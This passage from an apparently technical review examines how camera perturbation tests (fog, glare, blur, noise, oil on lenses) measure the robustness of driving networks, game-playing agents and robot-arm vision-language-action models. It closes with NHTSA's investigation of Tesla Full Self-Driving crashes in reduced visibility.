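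The paper's largest reported gain, from 5% to 85% under a dark, overcast sky, probably contains a misprint. The other success rates match their failure counts if each condition had 14 runs, although the text mentions 15 roads. The network failed 7 times under the dark sky before the extra training, which would be a success rate of 50%. With only 14 runs per condition, the other gains are uncertain too. Chance could easily explain the improvement in rain, from 6 successes to 11, but the improvement in fog, from 2 to 8, is just too large for that.

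The perturbed images may explain only part of the improvement. During the extra training, the network drove two new roads while a conventional controller, which knew the car's true position, recorded the correct command at every moment. This also taught the network to recover from its own mistakes. In the lane model, k may have increased, which helps in any weather. The higher success rate in clear conditions fits this explanation. Training a second network in the same way on the same new roads, but with clean images, would separate the two effects.

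The extra training also made the steering less smooth, raising jitter in clear weather from 2.3% to 5.2% of the lane width. The fog and rain were simulated too, so the results show that training on one kind of artificial bad weather helped with another. Lambertenghi and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unknown whether the training would help in real fog.

### Perturbations that move with time

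The perturbations in that study alter each frame independently. *PerturbationDrive* (Leonhard, Lambertenghi and Stocco, 2026) extends the software with effects that persist from frame to frame. For rain, snow, smoke, birds and glare, the program overlays successive frames of a green-screen video on the camera images, with the green made transparent. A separate effect imitates water drops on the lens. Each drop has a position, size and speed, and slides down the image with small random changes while new drops appear.

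This removes the flicker that lets an agent recover the scene by combining frames, but the effects still don't respond to the car. The snow in a prerecorded video falls the same way whether the car is parked or driving at 100 km/h, while real flakes would streak outwards as the car speeds up. Prerecorded glare stays in place when the car turns away from the sun. The car therefore can't reduce these effects by slowing down or changing direction, although such responses are a main reason to test in a closed loop. The drops on the lens are more realistic because they move with the camera, but they appear as translucent streaks and don't bend the light.

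The severity levels also match physical conditions only loosely. The program varies severity by setting the overlay's opacity between 20% and 100%, but heavier rain has more drops, not more opaque ones. A tester could instead film or generate separate videos for several rates of rainfall.

PerturbationDrive can place drops where the network is most sensitive, and it can search for the combination of road, perturbation and severity that causes the worst driving. Both options find failures efficiently, but they don't estimate how often real drops cause failures. Leonhard and colleagues present the tool without reporting failure rates for the moving effects, so it isn't yet known how much harder or easier these effects are than the older perturbations.

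*Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026) uses a simpler way to keep a fault in place. In CARLA, it picks one camera fault for each route and applies it to every frame, then replays the route once with a faulty laser scanner and once with both sensors faulty. This design suits a dirty lens or a damaged sensor, but it would be too severe for drops that a wiper removes every second.

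### Small image changes in Atari games

Games give researchers many closed-loop runs at little cost, and nobody gets hurt. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, used this to compare adversarial noise, computed from the policy to do the most harm, with simple changes that ignore the policy. The policies, of a type introduced in 2016, played five Atari games from the screen image. Korkmaz measured the harm as

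```
impact = (clean score − perturbed score) / (clean score − lowest possible score)
```

so 100% means that the policy lost everything it could lose. The table gives the impact, averaged over ten runs. The number in brackets is the perceptual distance, an estimate by another neural network of how different the altered image looks from the original.

| Game | Adversarial noise | Brightness and contrast | Blur | Rotation | Compression |
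|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 98% (0.07) | 97% (0.03) | 98% (0.17) | 100% (0.05) | 98% (0.02) |
| JamesBond | 45% (0.26) | 91% (0.01) | 64% (0.07) | 64% (0.03) | 88% (0.13) |
| Pong | 100% (0.61) | 100% (0.22) | 100% (0.04) | 99% (0.10) | 96% (0.25) |
| Riverraid | 93% (0.27) | 95% (0.21) | 95% (0.14) | 94% (0.04) | 80% (0.23) |
| TimePilot | 57% (0.13) | 66% (0.10) | 59% (0.20) | 58% (0.10) | 58% (0.16) |

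In 17 of the 20 comparisons, the simple change looks closer to the original than the adversarial noise does. The exceptions are blur in BankHeist and TimePilot, and compression in TimePilot. The simple changes did more harm in 14 of the 20, but outside JamesBond the extra harm was never more than about 10 percentage points, and the JamesBond figure for adversarial noise has a standard error of 23 points. Overall, the simple changes seem to have done about as much harm as the adversarial noise. Rotating the screen by 1.4 degrees wiped out the policy's score in BankHeist.

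Some of the changes are larger than Korkmaz's word "imperceptible" implies. In Riverraid, the program multiplied each pixel value by 2.4 and subtracted 275. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, this turns values below 115 black and values above 221 white. The perceptual distance is still lower than for the adversarial noise, so this measure may be a poor guide to how people see the flat colours of an old video game.

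Korkmaz then tested policies trained to resist small adversarial changes, including one that uses the state-adversarial method of Zhang and colleagues. In BankHeist and Pong, the simple changes reduced these policies' scores almost as much as those of ordinary policies. One of them did resist blur in BankHeist, with an impact of 0.3% against 98% for the ordinary policy. However, when Korkmaz raised every pixel by between about 3 and 20 levels, an adversarially trained policy's score collapsed while the ordinary policy's barely fell. Training against tiny changes in any direction therefore didn't protect the policy from a moderate change in one simple direction.

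A follow-up, *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024), offers a partial explanation. It finds the pattern of pixel changes to which a policy is most sensitive over a whole run, then measures how well the pattern from a perturbed run fits the sensitivities of a clean one, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). In the game Freeway, the fit was 0.99 between two clean runs and 0.91 with compressed images, but only 0.27 with blur and 0.14 with rotation. Blur and rotation thus gave the policy different weak points, so training that repairs the weak points found in clean images may not repair these. The study doesn't measure game scores, so it doesn't show how much each perturbation harms the agent's play.

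Korkmaz calls the simple changes "natural", meaning that they don't depend on the policy. Most of them are not natural in the physical sense, because an emulated game has no camera.

The lack of a camera also limits what the results imply for cars and drones. An Atari policy receives the walls of a maze at exactly the same pixels in every training frame, so a one-degree rotation is completely new to it. A driving network's view shifts and tilts constantly as the car moves, so its training images already include such changes. The experiments are good evidence that resistance to adversarial noise and resistance to ordinary image changes are separate properties, but they don't show how large the losses would be in systems with cameras.

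### Agents that plan with a learned model

Many current visual-control agents plan with a learned model of their world. They turn each image into a short list of numbers, predict how those numbers will change under various actions, and choose the actions with the best predicted outcome. *VIGOR* (Park, Myung and colleagues, 2026) argues that this makes them especially fragile. An unfamiliar image gives wrong starting numbers, and the error grows with each predicted step. The agent gets a correction only when it plans again from a new image, which is just as unfamiliar.

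The study that introduced VIGOR, a training method, trained agents on clean images and tested them under seven kinds of visual change, such as new backgrounds, different lighting and a moved camera. On six simulated control tasks, such as making a figure walk or balancing a pole on a cart, a planning agent called TD-MPC2 scored 599 out of a possible 1,000. VIGOR trains this agent to make the same predictions from altered and nearly unaltered images, which raised the score to 778.

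The other results only partly support the claim about fragility. DreamerV3, which also learns a world model, scored 635, slightly more than the 626 of DrQ-v2, which doesn't learn one. TD-MPC2 did worst, but this may reflect its particular design. Altering training images can also lower an agent's score. On two of the tasks, an agent trained with other pictures laid over all its images reached 48% of VIGOR's score, while one trained with only small random shifts reached 83%. VIGOR did well because it applied the strong alteration to only half of each training batch.

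The average over all seven changes does not measure sensor robustness, because it includes new backgrounds, which alter the agent's surroundings rather than its camera. The lighting and camera changes are closer to a test of sensor robustness, and Park and colleagues report that unseen camera rotations remain difficult. An agent that ignores a video playing in the background may still fail when its camera is bumped.

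A learned world model may be an advantage when the image disappears altogether. In *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation in Denied Sensor Environments* (Wisniewski, Chatzithanos and colleagues, 2024), a simulated robot had to drive to a pink ball in a 10 by 10 metre maze. Its camera image went black whenever it entered certain rectangular areas, which were placed at random for each run. DreamerV3 generally performed better during these blackouts than the other agents, plausibly because it carries information over from earlier frames and predicts what comes next. Training with blackouts improved performance during blackouts but usually reduced it when the camera worked normally.

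In this test the perturbation depends on the robot's position, so the robot's actions determine how long it lasts. The robot regains its view if it keeps going, but if it stops as soon as the image goes black, it stays blind until the run ends. This is a fair model of an unlit passage but not of a loose camera cable, because a cable fault would not depend on where the robot is, and stopping might be the safest thing to do.

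## Tests of robot arms in simulation and under physical changes

In a vision-language-action model that controls a robot arm, an image encoder turns each camera picture into numbers, and a small network called the projector converts them into a form that a language model accepts. The language model combines them with the written instruction to choose the next few movements. Most perturbation tests of these models use LIBERO, which has four suites of ten simulated table-top tasks. In the Spatial suite, the arm picks up a bowl identified by its position, and in Object, it puts a named grocery item in a basket. Goal has varied instructions, such as pushing a plate to the front of the stove, and Long has tasks with several steps. The tests are closed-loop, and a run succeeds only if the arm completes the task.

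### Relit scenes and altered images

A tester can imitate bad light in a simulator by changing the lamps and rendering the scene again, or by altering the finished picture. Relighting moves the shadows and highlights correctly and affects every camera consistently. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the two methods in separate tests. Its light tests change the lamp's colour and direction, the strength of highlights, and whether objects cast shadows. Its "sensor noise" tests alter the picture with motion blur, Gaussian blur, zoom blur, fog or frosted glass, none of which is electronic noise. The table gives success rates for five of the paper's ten models. PI-0 is the predecessor of the PI-0.5 model in the earlier tests of camera processing.

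| Model | Unaltered | Relit scene | Altered image |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 85.8% | 76.7% |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3% | 68.2% | 51.4% |
| PI-0 | 94.2% | 79.6% | 79.4% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 59.1% | 25.3% |
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 4.4% | 19.3% |

Relighting did more harm to OpenVLA, and altered images did more harm to UniVLA, so neither test can replace the other. A wrist camera helped in both tests. Fei and colleagues attribute this to its close view of the gripper and the object, which changes less with the room's light. To check this, they blacked out the main camera, and three models with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43% to 67% of runs. When they blacked out both cameras, success fell to almost zero.

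Guo and colleagues, whose RobustVLA tests are described above, also relit LIBERO scenes, with very different results. (A second 2025 paper uses the name RobustVLA for another method.) PI-0's success rate fell only from 96.0% to 94.3%, and OpenVLA still succeeded in 64.4% of runs, compared with 4.4% in Fei and colleagues' test. The two groups changed the lighting in different ways. Guo and colleagues varied the lamp's brightness and direction but not its colour, and their lamp jumps to a new random direction every three simulation steps. At 20 steps per second, that would be almost seven jumps a second, which doesn't happen in an ordinary room. Such frequent changes may also make the test easier, like the image shifts that *RoboPRO* redraws in every frame.

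Fei and colleagues also combined perturbations in pairs, with 2,000 runs of OpenVLA-OFT for each test. Let s₀₀ be the success rate without perturbation, s₁₀ and s₀₁ the rates with one perturbation each, and s₁₁ the rate with both. Their measure of interaction simplifies to

```
gap = (s₁₁ · s₀₀ − s₁₀ · s₀₁) / (s₀₀ + s₁₀ + s₀₁ + s₁₁)²
```

The gap is zero if each perturbation removes the same share of successes whether or not the other is present. In the table above, OpenVLA-OFT keeps 88% of its normal success under relighting and 79% with altered images. Without interaction, it would keep 70% of its normal success under both, which is a success rate of about 68%. Fei and colleagues found consistently negative gaps, so the combinations they tested reduced success more than this calculation predicts. Poor light, noise and motion blur occur together in a dim room, so testing them one at a time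 would make the arm look more reliable than it is.

Training on similar changes helps. After further training on more than 20,000 successful runs in altered scenes, a version of OpenVLA-OFT improved from 78.6% to 89.3% with altered images and from 92.7% to 94.9% in relit scenes. But the training and test conditions were very similar (camera angles, for example, differed by only 5 degrees), so these gains are weak evidence about kinds of change not included in the training.

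### Whether the labels match the physics

Guo and colleagues describe their motion blur as a convolution, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. The weights G depend on the horizontal distance u and the vertical distance v from the pixel. Their formula and the one for a horizontal streak of length L are

```
their blur:   G(u, v) = exp(−(u² + v²) / 2σ²) / (2πσ²)     with σ = 1 pixel
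a streak:     G(u, v) = 1/L  if v = 0 and |u| ≤ L/2,  otherwise 0
```

The first formula contains only u² + v², the squared distance, so it blurs the image equally in every direction, as a slightly soft lens does. In any one direction, it spreads light about as much as a 3.5-pixel streak. PI-0 lost only 2.3 percentage points under this blur, but that is weak evidence of how an arm would perform when its wrist camera moves fast.

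Fei and colleagues' motion blur has a direction, but they choose it at random instead of taking it from the camera's movement. *StableVLA* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied the directional blur from the common corruptions to a small model, VLA-Adapter. In the Object suite, the model's success rate fell from 96.8% to 11.6% at severity 3 and to zero at severity 4. The models differ, so the blur may not explain the whole contrast with PI-0, but the term "motion blur" alone is not enough to predict which result to expect.

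The dead-pixel test, by contrast, is too severe to be realistic. It sets a tenth of all pixels to black or white, or about 5,000 in a 224 by 224 image. PI-0's success rate fell to 20.8%, but an owner would replace a camera long before it had that many dead pixels. The alteration looks more like errors from a bad data cable.

Strength can matter more than the type of alteration. *STRONG-VLA* tests OpenVLA with Gaussian noise at two strengths. The original model succeeded in 65.5% of runs at an intermediate setting, but in 0.8% when the noise had a standard deviation of 70 brightness levels out of 255, the setting that Guo and colleagues use. This stronger setting is three and a half times the mildest one in the common set, and even the mildest resembles a camera in very poor light. A claim about whether OpenVLA can cope with Gaussian noise is therefore uninformative unless it includes the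 noise strength.

The strength also affects which training method looks better. Guo and colleagues' training raised OpenVLA's success under the strong noise from 0.8% to 60.9%, while the training in *STRONG-VLA* left it at 1.0%. For colour changes the order reverses, with 38.1% for Guo and colleagues' method and 69.3% for the one in *STRONG-VLA*. *STRONG-VLA* reports that all models were evaluated on identical task instances, but all 30 of its figures for the competing methods and the original models match, to the decimal, those that Guo and colleagues had already published, so they were probably copied.

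*STRONG-VLA* simulates dirty lenses by masking square or rectangular blocks of the image. Real dirt on a lens has soft edges because it is too close to be in focus, so a sharp-edged block could only be an object farther away in the scene. The paper also uses the blocks to imitate clutter and the robot's own arm, which is easier to justify, although a real arm would cover different parts of the image as it moved.

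One such block reduced OpenVLA's success rate from 70.25% to 35.75%, but OpenVLA-OFT's only from 96.5% to 94.5%. The wrist camera may again explain the difference. Training on perturbed images helped little here, adding 4 points for OpenVLA and less than 1 for OpenVLA-OFT.

The paper's imitation of video compression is also doubtful, because it only varies the usual kinds of random noise from frame to frame, without the blocks and smears of real compressed video. The results are still useful for comparing varying noise with the ordinary version. For all four kinds of noise, the original OpenVLA did between 5.5 and 8.5 points better with the varying version, as one would expect if changing errors partly cancel out, although the two versions may also differ in strength.

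### The same fog on four sets of tasks

Fu and colleagues tested 19 corruptions, the common 15 and four related ones, at severities 3 to 5. They compared VLA-Adapter with StableVLA, their own variant of it. StableVLA replaces the projector with one that weakens features that do not vary together with the others, on the theory that random noise produces such features and objects do not. They trained it without corrupted images, so it could not have learned to recognise the corruptions. Each figure in the table is a success rate over 500 runs.

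| Suite | VLA-Adapter, clean | VLA-Adapter, fog 3 | VLA-Adapter, fog 4 | VLA-Adapter, fog 5 | StableVLA, fog 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 96.0% | 98.6% | 98.0% | 93.6% | 94.4% |
| Object | 96.8% | 63.4% | 11.8% | 0.2% | 94.8% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 77.4% | 71.0% | 46.2% | 81.4% |
| Long | 94.4% | 52.4% | 37.0% | 12.6% | 57.0% |

With the thickest fog, VLA-Adapter did almost as well as usual in the Spatial suite but succeeded only once in 500 runs in the Object suite. A tester who ran only the Spatial suite would have called the model robust to fog, and one who saw only the 38% average over the four suites would have missed how much the results varied. The fog filter is the same throughout, so the difference must come from the scenes, the tasks or the model's weights. Fu and colleagues tuned StableVLA separately for each suite, and VLA-Adapter probably also has separate weights for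 each.

Even the high Spatial score may overstate how well the model handles fog. Fei and colleagues found that success dropped sharply when they moved the target objects, which suggests that many models have learned where the objects usually are. A model that has learned the bowl's usual position can reach it with only the rough view that fog leaves. Adding fog and moving the bowl in the same run would test whether the arm can find the bowl through the fog.

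The severity levels are also unreliable. In the Object suite, VLA-Adapter succeeded in 63.0% of runs at snow level 3, 7.6% at level 4 and 59.2% at level 5. With 500 runs at each level, chance can't explain the dip, so level 4 was much harder for this arm than the strongest snow. *LIBERO-Plus* also uses levels 1 to 5 in two senses. For blur and fog, the level is the strength of the filter, but for whole tasks it is set by how many of four chosen models failed, so those four models score 100% on level 1 and zero on level 5 by definition.

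Fog is also hard to justify in a test of an indoor arm. A visibility of 50 metres is dense fog on a road, but by the fog equation, an object one metre from the camera would still keep 94% of its contrast. Halving the contrast at that distance would take a visibility of about 4 metres, as in a room full of smoke or steam. A warehouse arm beside a freezer might encounter something like this for a few seconds, but an arm in LIBERO's kitchen and tabletop scenes would not.

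Because the fog filter in the common set ignores distance, it may be a rough stand-in for a different fault, a thin film of moisture or grease on the lens. A tester who uses it this way should rename it and add some blur.

### When the outputs look almost the same

RoboChallenge's 2025 paper is more reassuring than these benchmarks. It claims, based on the single-input comparison of outputs described at the start, that vision-language-action models are insensitive to background changes and occlusion.

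Closed-loop results support the claim for only some models. When Fei and colleagues changed the textures of the walls and the table, OpenVLA-OFT fell from 97.1% to 92.4%, PI-0 from 94.2% to 78.5%, and WorldVLA from 79.1% to 14.5%. New textures test this claim even though they change the robot's surroundings rather than its sensor. The square blocks also affected the models unequally. OpenVLA-OFT lost 2 points, and OpenVLA lost more than 34.

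How closely the outputs have to match depends on whether the remaining errors are random or constant. Guo and colleagues added errors directly to PI-0's actions, whose components run from −1 to 1. Random errors of up to 0.04 in either direction reduced its success rate from 96.0% to 63.5%, while a constant error of 0.03 reduced it to 23.0%. A shift of 0.03 is 1.5% of the full range, and most people would say that the original and shifted curves agree on a graph of the arm's planned movements.

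An image perturbation can cause errors that average out over a run or errors that don't, and RoboChallenge's check can't distinguish them because it uses only one input. Repeating the check on every frame of a recorded run would show whether the differences average out. Where the check conflicts with closed-loop success rates, the success rates should count for much more.

### Lamps, oil and plastic on real robots

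Guo and colleagues also used a real arm, a Fairino FR5 with one camera on a stand and one on the wrist. They trained the models on 25 demonstrations for each of four tasks, such as putting bread on a plate. Without perturbations, all models succeeded in every run. The team then perturbed the actions, the instructions, the images and the surroundings, with ten runs per task for each category. RobustVLA succeeded 65.6 percentage points more often than the best competing method (105 more successes in 160 runs).

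Only some of those runs tested a physical change in what the cameras saw. The image noise was the same software noise as in the simulation. To change the surroundings, the team added a neon lamp and put unrelated objects on the table. The 40 runs in this category cover both changes, so they don't isolate the effect of the lamp. In these runs, the arm sometimes drove straight down towards the table when shadows changed how deep the scene appeared, a kind of failure that a success rate doesn't show.

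In simulation, relighting had lowered PI-0's score by less than 2 points. The real lamp may have been harsher, but the small number of demonstrations probably also matters. On one of the four tasks, PI-0 succeeded in 37.5% of perturbed runs after 25 demonstrations and in 65.0% after 100, while RobustVLA's success rate rose from 92.5% to 95.0%. A model with little training on a particular table may therefore be far more fragile than its LIBERO score suggests.

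*STRONG-VLA* also reports a larger effect on a real arm than in simulation. Random colour changes reduced OpenVLA-OFT's success by only 2 points in simulation, but the same kind of alteration reduced it from 18 successes in 20 runs to 6 on a real arm. The colour change was still a filter, so this comparison is evidence about the gap between simulated and real robots, not about the effect of real lamps. The best evidence so far on real lighting is Liu and colleagues' test in a dim room.

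Fu and colleagues compared filters and physical faults more directly. They tested a two-armed robot with oil smeared on its camera lens, with plastic covering the lens, and with digitally added noise and defocus blur. The robot performed four tasks, including pouring water and packing a doll in a box, ten times each in every setting. The published table lists changes from the clean score, and the figures below convert these into average success rates over the four tasks.

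| Condition | PI-0.5 | VLA-Adapter | StableVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean lens | 82.5% | 57.5% | 60% |
| Digital noise, severities 2 to 4 | 21% | 8% | 33% |
| Digital defocus, severities 3 to 5 | 57% | 23% | 47% |
| Oil on the lens | 62.5% | 35% | 50% |
| Plastic cover | 52.5% | 20% | 47.5% |

StableVLA loses the least under nearly every condition, as Fu and colleagues emphasise. But PI-0.5 starts from a much higher score, and with oil on the lens it still succeeded more often than StableVLA in all four tasks. Someone choosing between them for a greasy kitchen would care about the success rate, not the drop, and would pick PI-0.5. Under digital noise, they would pick StableVLA by the same measure.

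Digital defocus was a better substitute. It ranked the three models in the same order as oil and plastic did, and its success rates are within about 5 points of those for the plastic cover. This makes physical sense because a sheet of plastic close to the lens mainly blurs the picture. However, the agreement is based on only three models and an average over three arbitrary severities, and it would not have held with a thicker cover.

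Oil and plastic produce effects that no filter in these studies reproduces. Oil bends light from bright objects into other parts of the picture, and the effect changes when the arm or a lamp moves. A new lamp creates highlights on the cup itself, changes the camera's automatic exposure, and may dazzle one camera while helping another. A physical test includes these effects even if the tester didn't anticipate them. Physical trials can also reveal a bad filter, as the table shows for noise.

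Tests on real arms use few runs, so the measured success rates are uncertain. If an arm succeeds in 6 of 10 runs, its true success rate could be anywhere from 26% to 88% at 95% confidence. In *STRONG-VLA*, the real arm completed one task in 8 of 10 clean runs before the robustness training and in 6 of 10 after it, which is no evidence that the training did harm. Pooling four tasks helps only a little. PI-0.5's 25 successes in 40 runs with oil and StableVLA's 20 in 40 could easily come from equally good models. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size would require about 240 runs per model. A simulator can do 500 runs for every filter without anyone resetting the table.

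A smear of oil is also hard to repeat. If the team cleans the lens between models, the second model gets a different smear, and if the team leaves the lens alone, the oil may spread. The team could photograph a white wall and a test chart through the smear before each session, build a filter from the photographs and use it in hundreds of simulated runs. On the real arm, the team could alternate clean and dirty runs, keeping each object on its own marked spot so that an awkwardly placed cup affects both conditions equally.

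## Crashes in glare, fog and dust on public roads

Crash investigations start with conditions that drivers met on ordinary trips, whereas a team that smears oil on a robot's lens chooses the condition itself. One current investigation concerns Tesla's driver-assistance software, *Full Self-Driving* (FSD), which drives the car using cameras alone. The driver must supervise and be ready to take over.

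### From four crash reports to an engineering analysis

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened preliminary evaluation PE24031 on 17 October 2024. It had received four reports of Teslas that crashed with Full Self-Driving (FSD) engaged after entering an area where conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust reduced visibility (NHTSA, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2024). A pedestrian was killed in one of the crashes, and another involved a reported injury.

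NHTSA told Tesla in a letter, *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), that it would examine how well FSD performs in reduced visibility. On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, with a narrower focus. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) describes the suspected defect as FSD's failure to detect its own degraded state in poor visibility and to warn the driver appropriately. The analysis covers about 3.2 million cars and nine crashes, and NHTSA planned to examine six more incidents that might be related.

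NHTSA is still investigating this allegation and has not made a finding. Electrek (2026) explains that an engineering analysis is the last step before the regulator closes a case or pushes for a recall. NHTSA has said only that the available data "raise concerns". In the crashes it had reviewed, FSD either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

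Any camera loses distant objects in dense enough fog, so a missed lorry doesn't by itself establish this defect. A test of the allegation also has to record whether and when the system reported that its images had become unreliable. Lambertenghi and colleagues, for example, counted lane departures and slow runs, so a car that warned its driver before leaving the lane would have scored no better than one that didn't.

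### Conditions the vehicle cannot clear

NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests on 2 July 2026, in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). In it, NHTSA defines reduced visibility as circumstances, such as airborne obscurants or light sources, "that the vehicle cannot clear" and that stop the system from properly classifying objects or the path ahead. According to a footnote, a vehicle may clear general rain with wipers, darkness with headlights, and light shining into the camera with exposure compensation.

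Tests should therefore simulate both the condition and the car's correction for it. A rain test should show the windscreen as the wipers leave it, and a night test should include the car's headlights. The most useful tests are at the point where the correction stops being enough, such as when rain covers the glass faster than the wipers can clear it or a pedestrian is just beyond the reach of the headlights.

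Reducing the exposure only partly restores the contrast lost to glare. In the earlier glare example, the lane marking and road had linear values of 0.4 and 0.2. If a low sun adds 0.8 to both, the camera records both as pure white. Halving the exposure brings them down to 0.6 and 0.5, so the marking is visible again, but it is only 20% brighter than the road instead of twice as bright. A tester who adds glare without adjusting the exposure gives the network a white patch that a working camera would have avoided, but assuming that exposure control solves the problem ignores the remaining loss of contrast.

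Tesla told investors in April 2025 that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation that glare causes, according to the NHTSA notice that closed the preliminary evaluation. NHTSA has since asked for a technical description and test results. If the phrase means that the network receives raw sensor values instead of finished images, a tester would have to add the glare to the raw values. The network would avoid the losses in the tone curve, but it would still receive the extra shot noise. Suppose a lane marking produces 400 electrons per pixel and the road 200. The difference of 200 electrons is ten times the marking's shot noise of 20. Glare that adds 8,000 electrons per pixel leaves the difference unchanged but raises the noise to √8,400, or about 92 electrons, so the difference is only about twice the noise. Averaging over many pixels would still reveal a long lane marking, but it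 would help less with a distant pedestrian, who covers few pixels.

The definition depends partly on how the system performs. Fog counts as reduced visibility only if it stops the system from classifying what is ahead, so the same fog may count for one car and not for another. That suits an investigation that starts from crashes, but testers can't use it to decide in advance which fog to simulate. The definition also doesn't mention dirt on the lens. Mud that the car can't wash off seems to fit the words "cannot clear", although all the examples are things in the air or sources of light.

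### Performance at a stated visibility

Another NHTSA request avoids the circularity by asking for measured performance. It asks Tesla to state the maximum distances at which the system detects and classifies objects, and how accurately it measures their relative velocity. NHTSA wants these figures for clear, well-lit conditions, fog, smoke, and glare or direct sunlight. For conditions that vary in severity, Tesla is to give physical parameters such as visibility range or fog density.

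A tester could place a stationary car on a simulated road and record how far away the system first detects it at visibilities of 600, 300, 100 and 50 metres. The fog filter in the common corruptions can't provide these figures because its effect doesn't vary with distance.

Estimating relative velocity also requires a consistent sequence of images. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car 1.8 metres wide appears 30 pixels wide at 60 metres. If the gap closes at 10 metres per second, the car's image widens by less than 3 pixels in half a second. A one-pixel error in the final width changes the estimated closing speed by almost 4 metres per second. If the tester redraws the fog for every frame, the car's faint edges may shift by a pixel, and the test would then measure the effect of this flicker.

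The answers will also depend on which sensors the car has. Tesla began dropping radar and relying on cameras alone in mid-2021, and NHTSA has asked for everything related to an internal company document called "Radar Saves Us". The regulator considers the document relevant to the limits of a camera-only system, but the title doesn't establish what Tesla's engineers concluded.

### Warning the driver in time

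NHTSA wants to know how long FSD takes to recognise an obscured view after it first appears, how long it then takes to decide whether to stay engaged, when it alerts the driver, and how much time passes between the alert and disengagement. A test that begins in thick fog can't measure the first delay, so the fog has to build up during the run or the car has to drive into it.

The alert often has to come before any obstacle is visible. At 100 km/h, a driver who takes 2 seconds to react travels 56 metres before braking and another 77 metres while braking, or 133 metres in all. If the camera can detect a stationary lorry in fog from only 80 metres, an alert triggered by the lorry would come almost 2 seconds too late, so the fog itself has to trigger it. A tester therefore needs some runs in which fog thickens over an empty road, where an agent that steers correctly but gives no alert would fail,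 and others in which the fog hides a vehicle.

A handover should not end the run either. NHTSA counts a crash if FSD was engaged at any time in the 15 seconds before it, and at 100 km/h a car covers more than 400 metres in that time. A simulated test could apply the same rule by having a model of a human driver take over and continuing the run for at least 15 seconds. A system that hands over control one second before hitting the lorry would then fail.

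The three correct responses to a perturbation are carrying on, slowing down and handing over to a driver, and a driverless car can't hand over. *US agency asks Tesla to answer questions on Texas robotaxi plan* (The Star, 2025) reports that in May 2025 NHTSA asked how Tesla's planned robotaxis would react to reduced visibility. Without a driver, the car has to slow down or stop by itself, so a tester could use the same foggy images for cars with and without drivers but would need different pass criteria.

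A detector that always raises the alarm would pass any test made up only of fog and glare. NHTSA therefore asks how often Tesla's visibility detectors were right and wrong in both degraded and clear conditions. Even a low false-alarm rate matters because clear conditions are much more common. Suppose visibility is poor in one minute out of every 500, and a detector raises the alarm in 95% of those minutes and in 1% of the clear ones. In 100,000 minutes, it gives 190 correct alarms and 998 false ones. Drivers who get about five false alarms for every correct one may start to ignore the alarms. The test set should therefore include plenty of clear driving and scenes that resemble a fault, such as the clouds that Das and colleagues' network misclassified as dirt.

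NHTSA also asks why Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime. Testers can alter camera images to find out when the system issues an alert, but they need a study with human drivers to learn whether drivers notice a silent yellow message in time.

### What the crash records can show

The nine crashes are good evidence that glare, fog and dust belong in tests of a camera-only road car. The common corruptions include fog, but not sun glare or dust. In each of the further crashes in Tesla's answers, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. This suggests that the test scenes should also include a vehicle ahead, since a test that adds haze only to empty roads would miss this kind of failure.

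The records do not provide a failure rate, which for fog would be

```
crash rate in fog = crashes in fog / miles driven in fog
```

The number of miles driven in fog is missing. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage by car model and driving mode, such as FSD or manual, but not by visibility. Nine crashes would mean one every 1.1 million miles if the cars drove 10 million miles in reduced visibility, or one every 11 million if they drove 100 million. Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) gives an overall figure, taken from Tesla's data, of about 5.1 to 5.7 million miles between major collisions with FSD engaged. Under these two example mileages, crashes in poor visibility could be about five times as frequent as that or half as frequent. The comparison is also rough because Tesla counts only collisions in which an airbag deployed, while NHTSA's definition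 includes any impact that causes damage or injury.

Tesla also reports one major collision every 2.1 million miles for its cars when people drive them with active safety features on. The comparison favours FSD overall, but it doesn't show whether FSD or a human driver does better in fog. FSD could be safer in clear weather, when most driving happens, and more dangerous in fog. Drivers also choose when to use FSD, and some may switch it off when they see a fog bank. A fair comparison would need crash rates for both in similar fog.

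The number of crashes is uncertain too. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. Tesla did not submit its report of the fatal crash on 28 November 2023 until 27 June 2024. In *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), part of a separate audit, NHTSA says that Tesla filed numerous crash reports several months or more after the crashes. Crash reports also exclude cases where FSD warns the driver in time and nobody crashes, so they can't show what share of fog banks it detects.

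### Whether the image caused the crash

A report that the sun was low and FSD was engaged does not establish that glare changed FSD's output. The car may have been travelling too fast for any system to stop, and the sun may also have dazzled the driver. To isolate the effect of glare on the software, an investigator could film the same stretch of road with the same type of camera under an overcast sky, add glare from the sun's recorded direction, and run the same software on both versions. Detecting the vehicle ahead only in the version without glare would be strong evidence that glare was the cause. Removing glare from the original recording works less well because saturated pixels contain no detail to recover.

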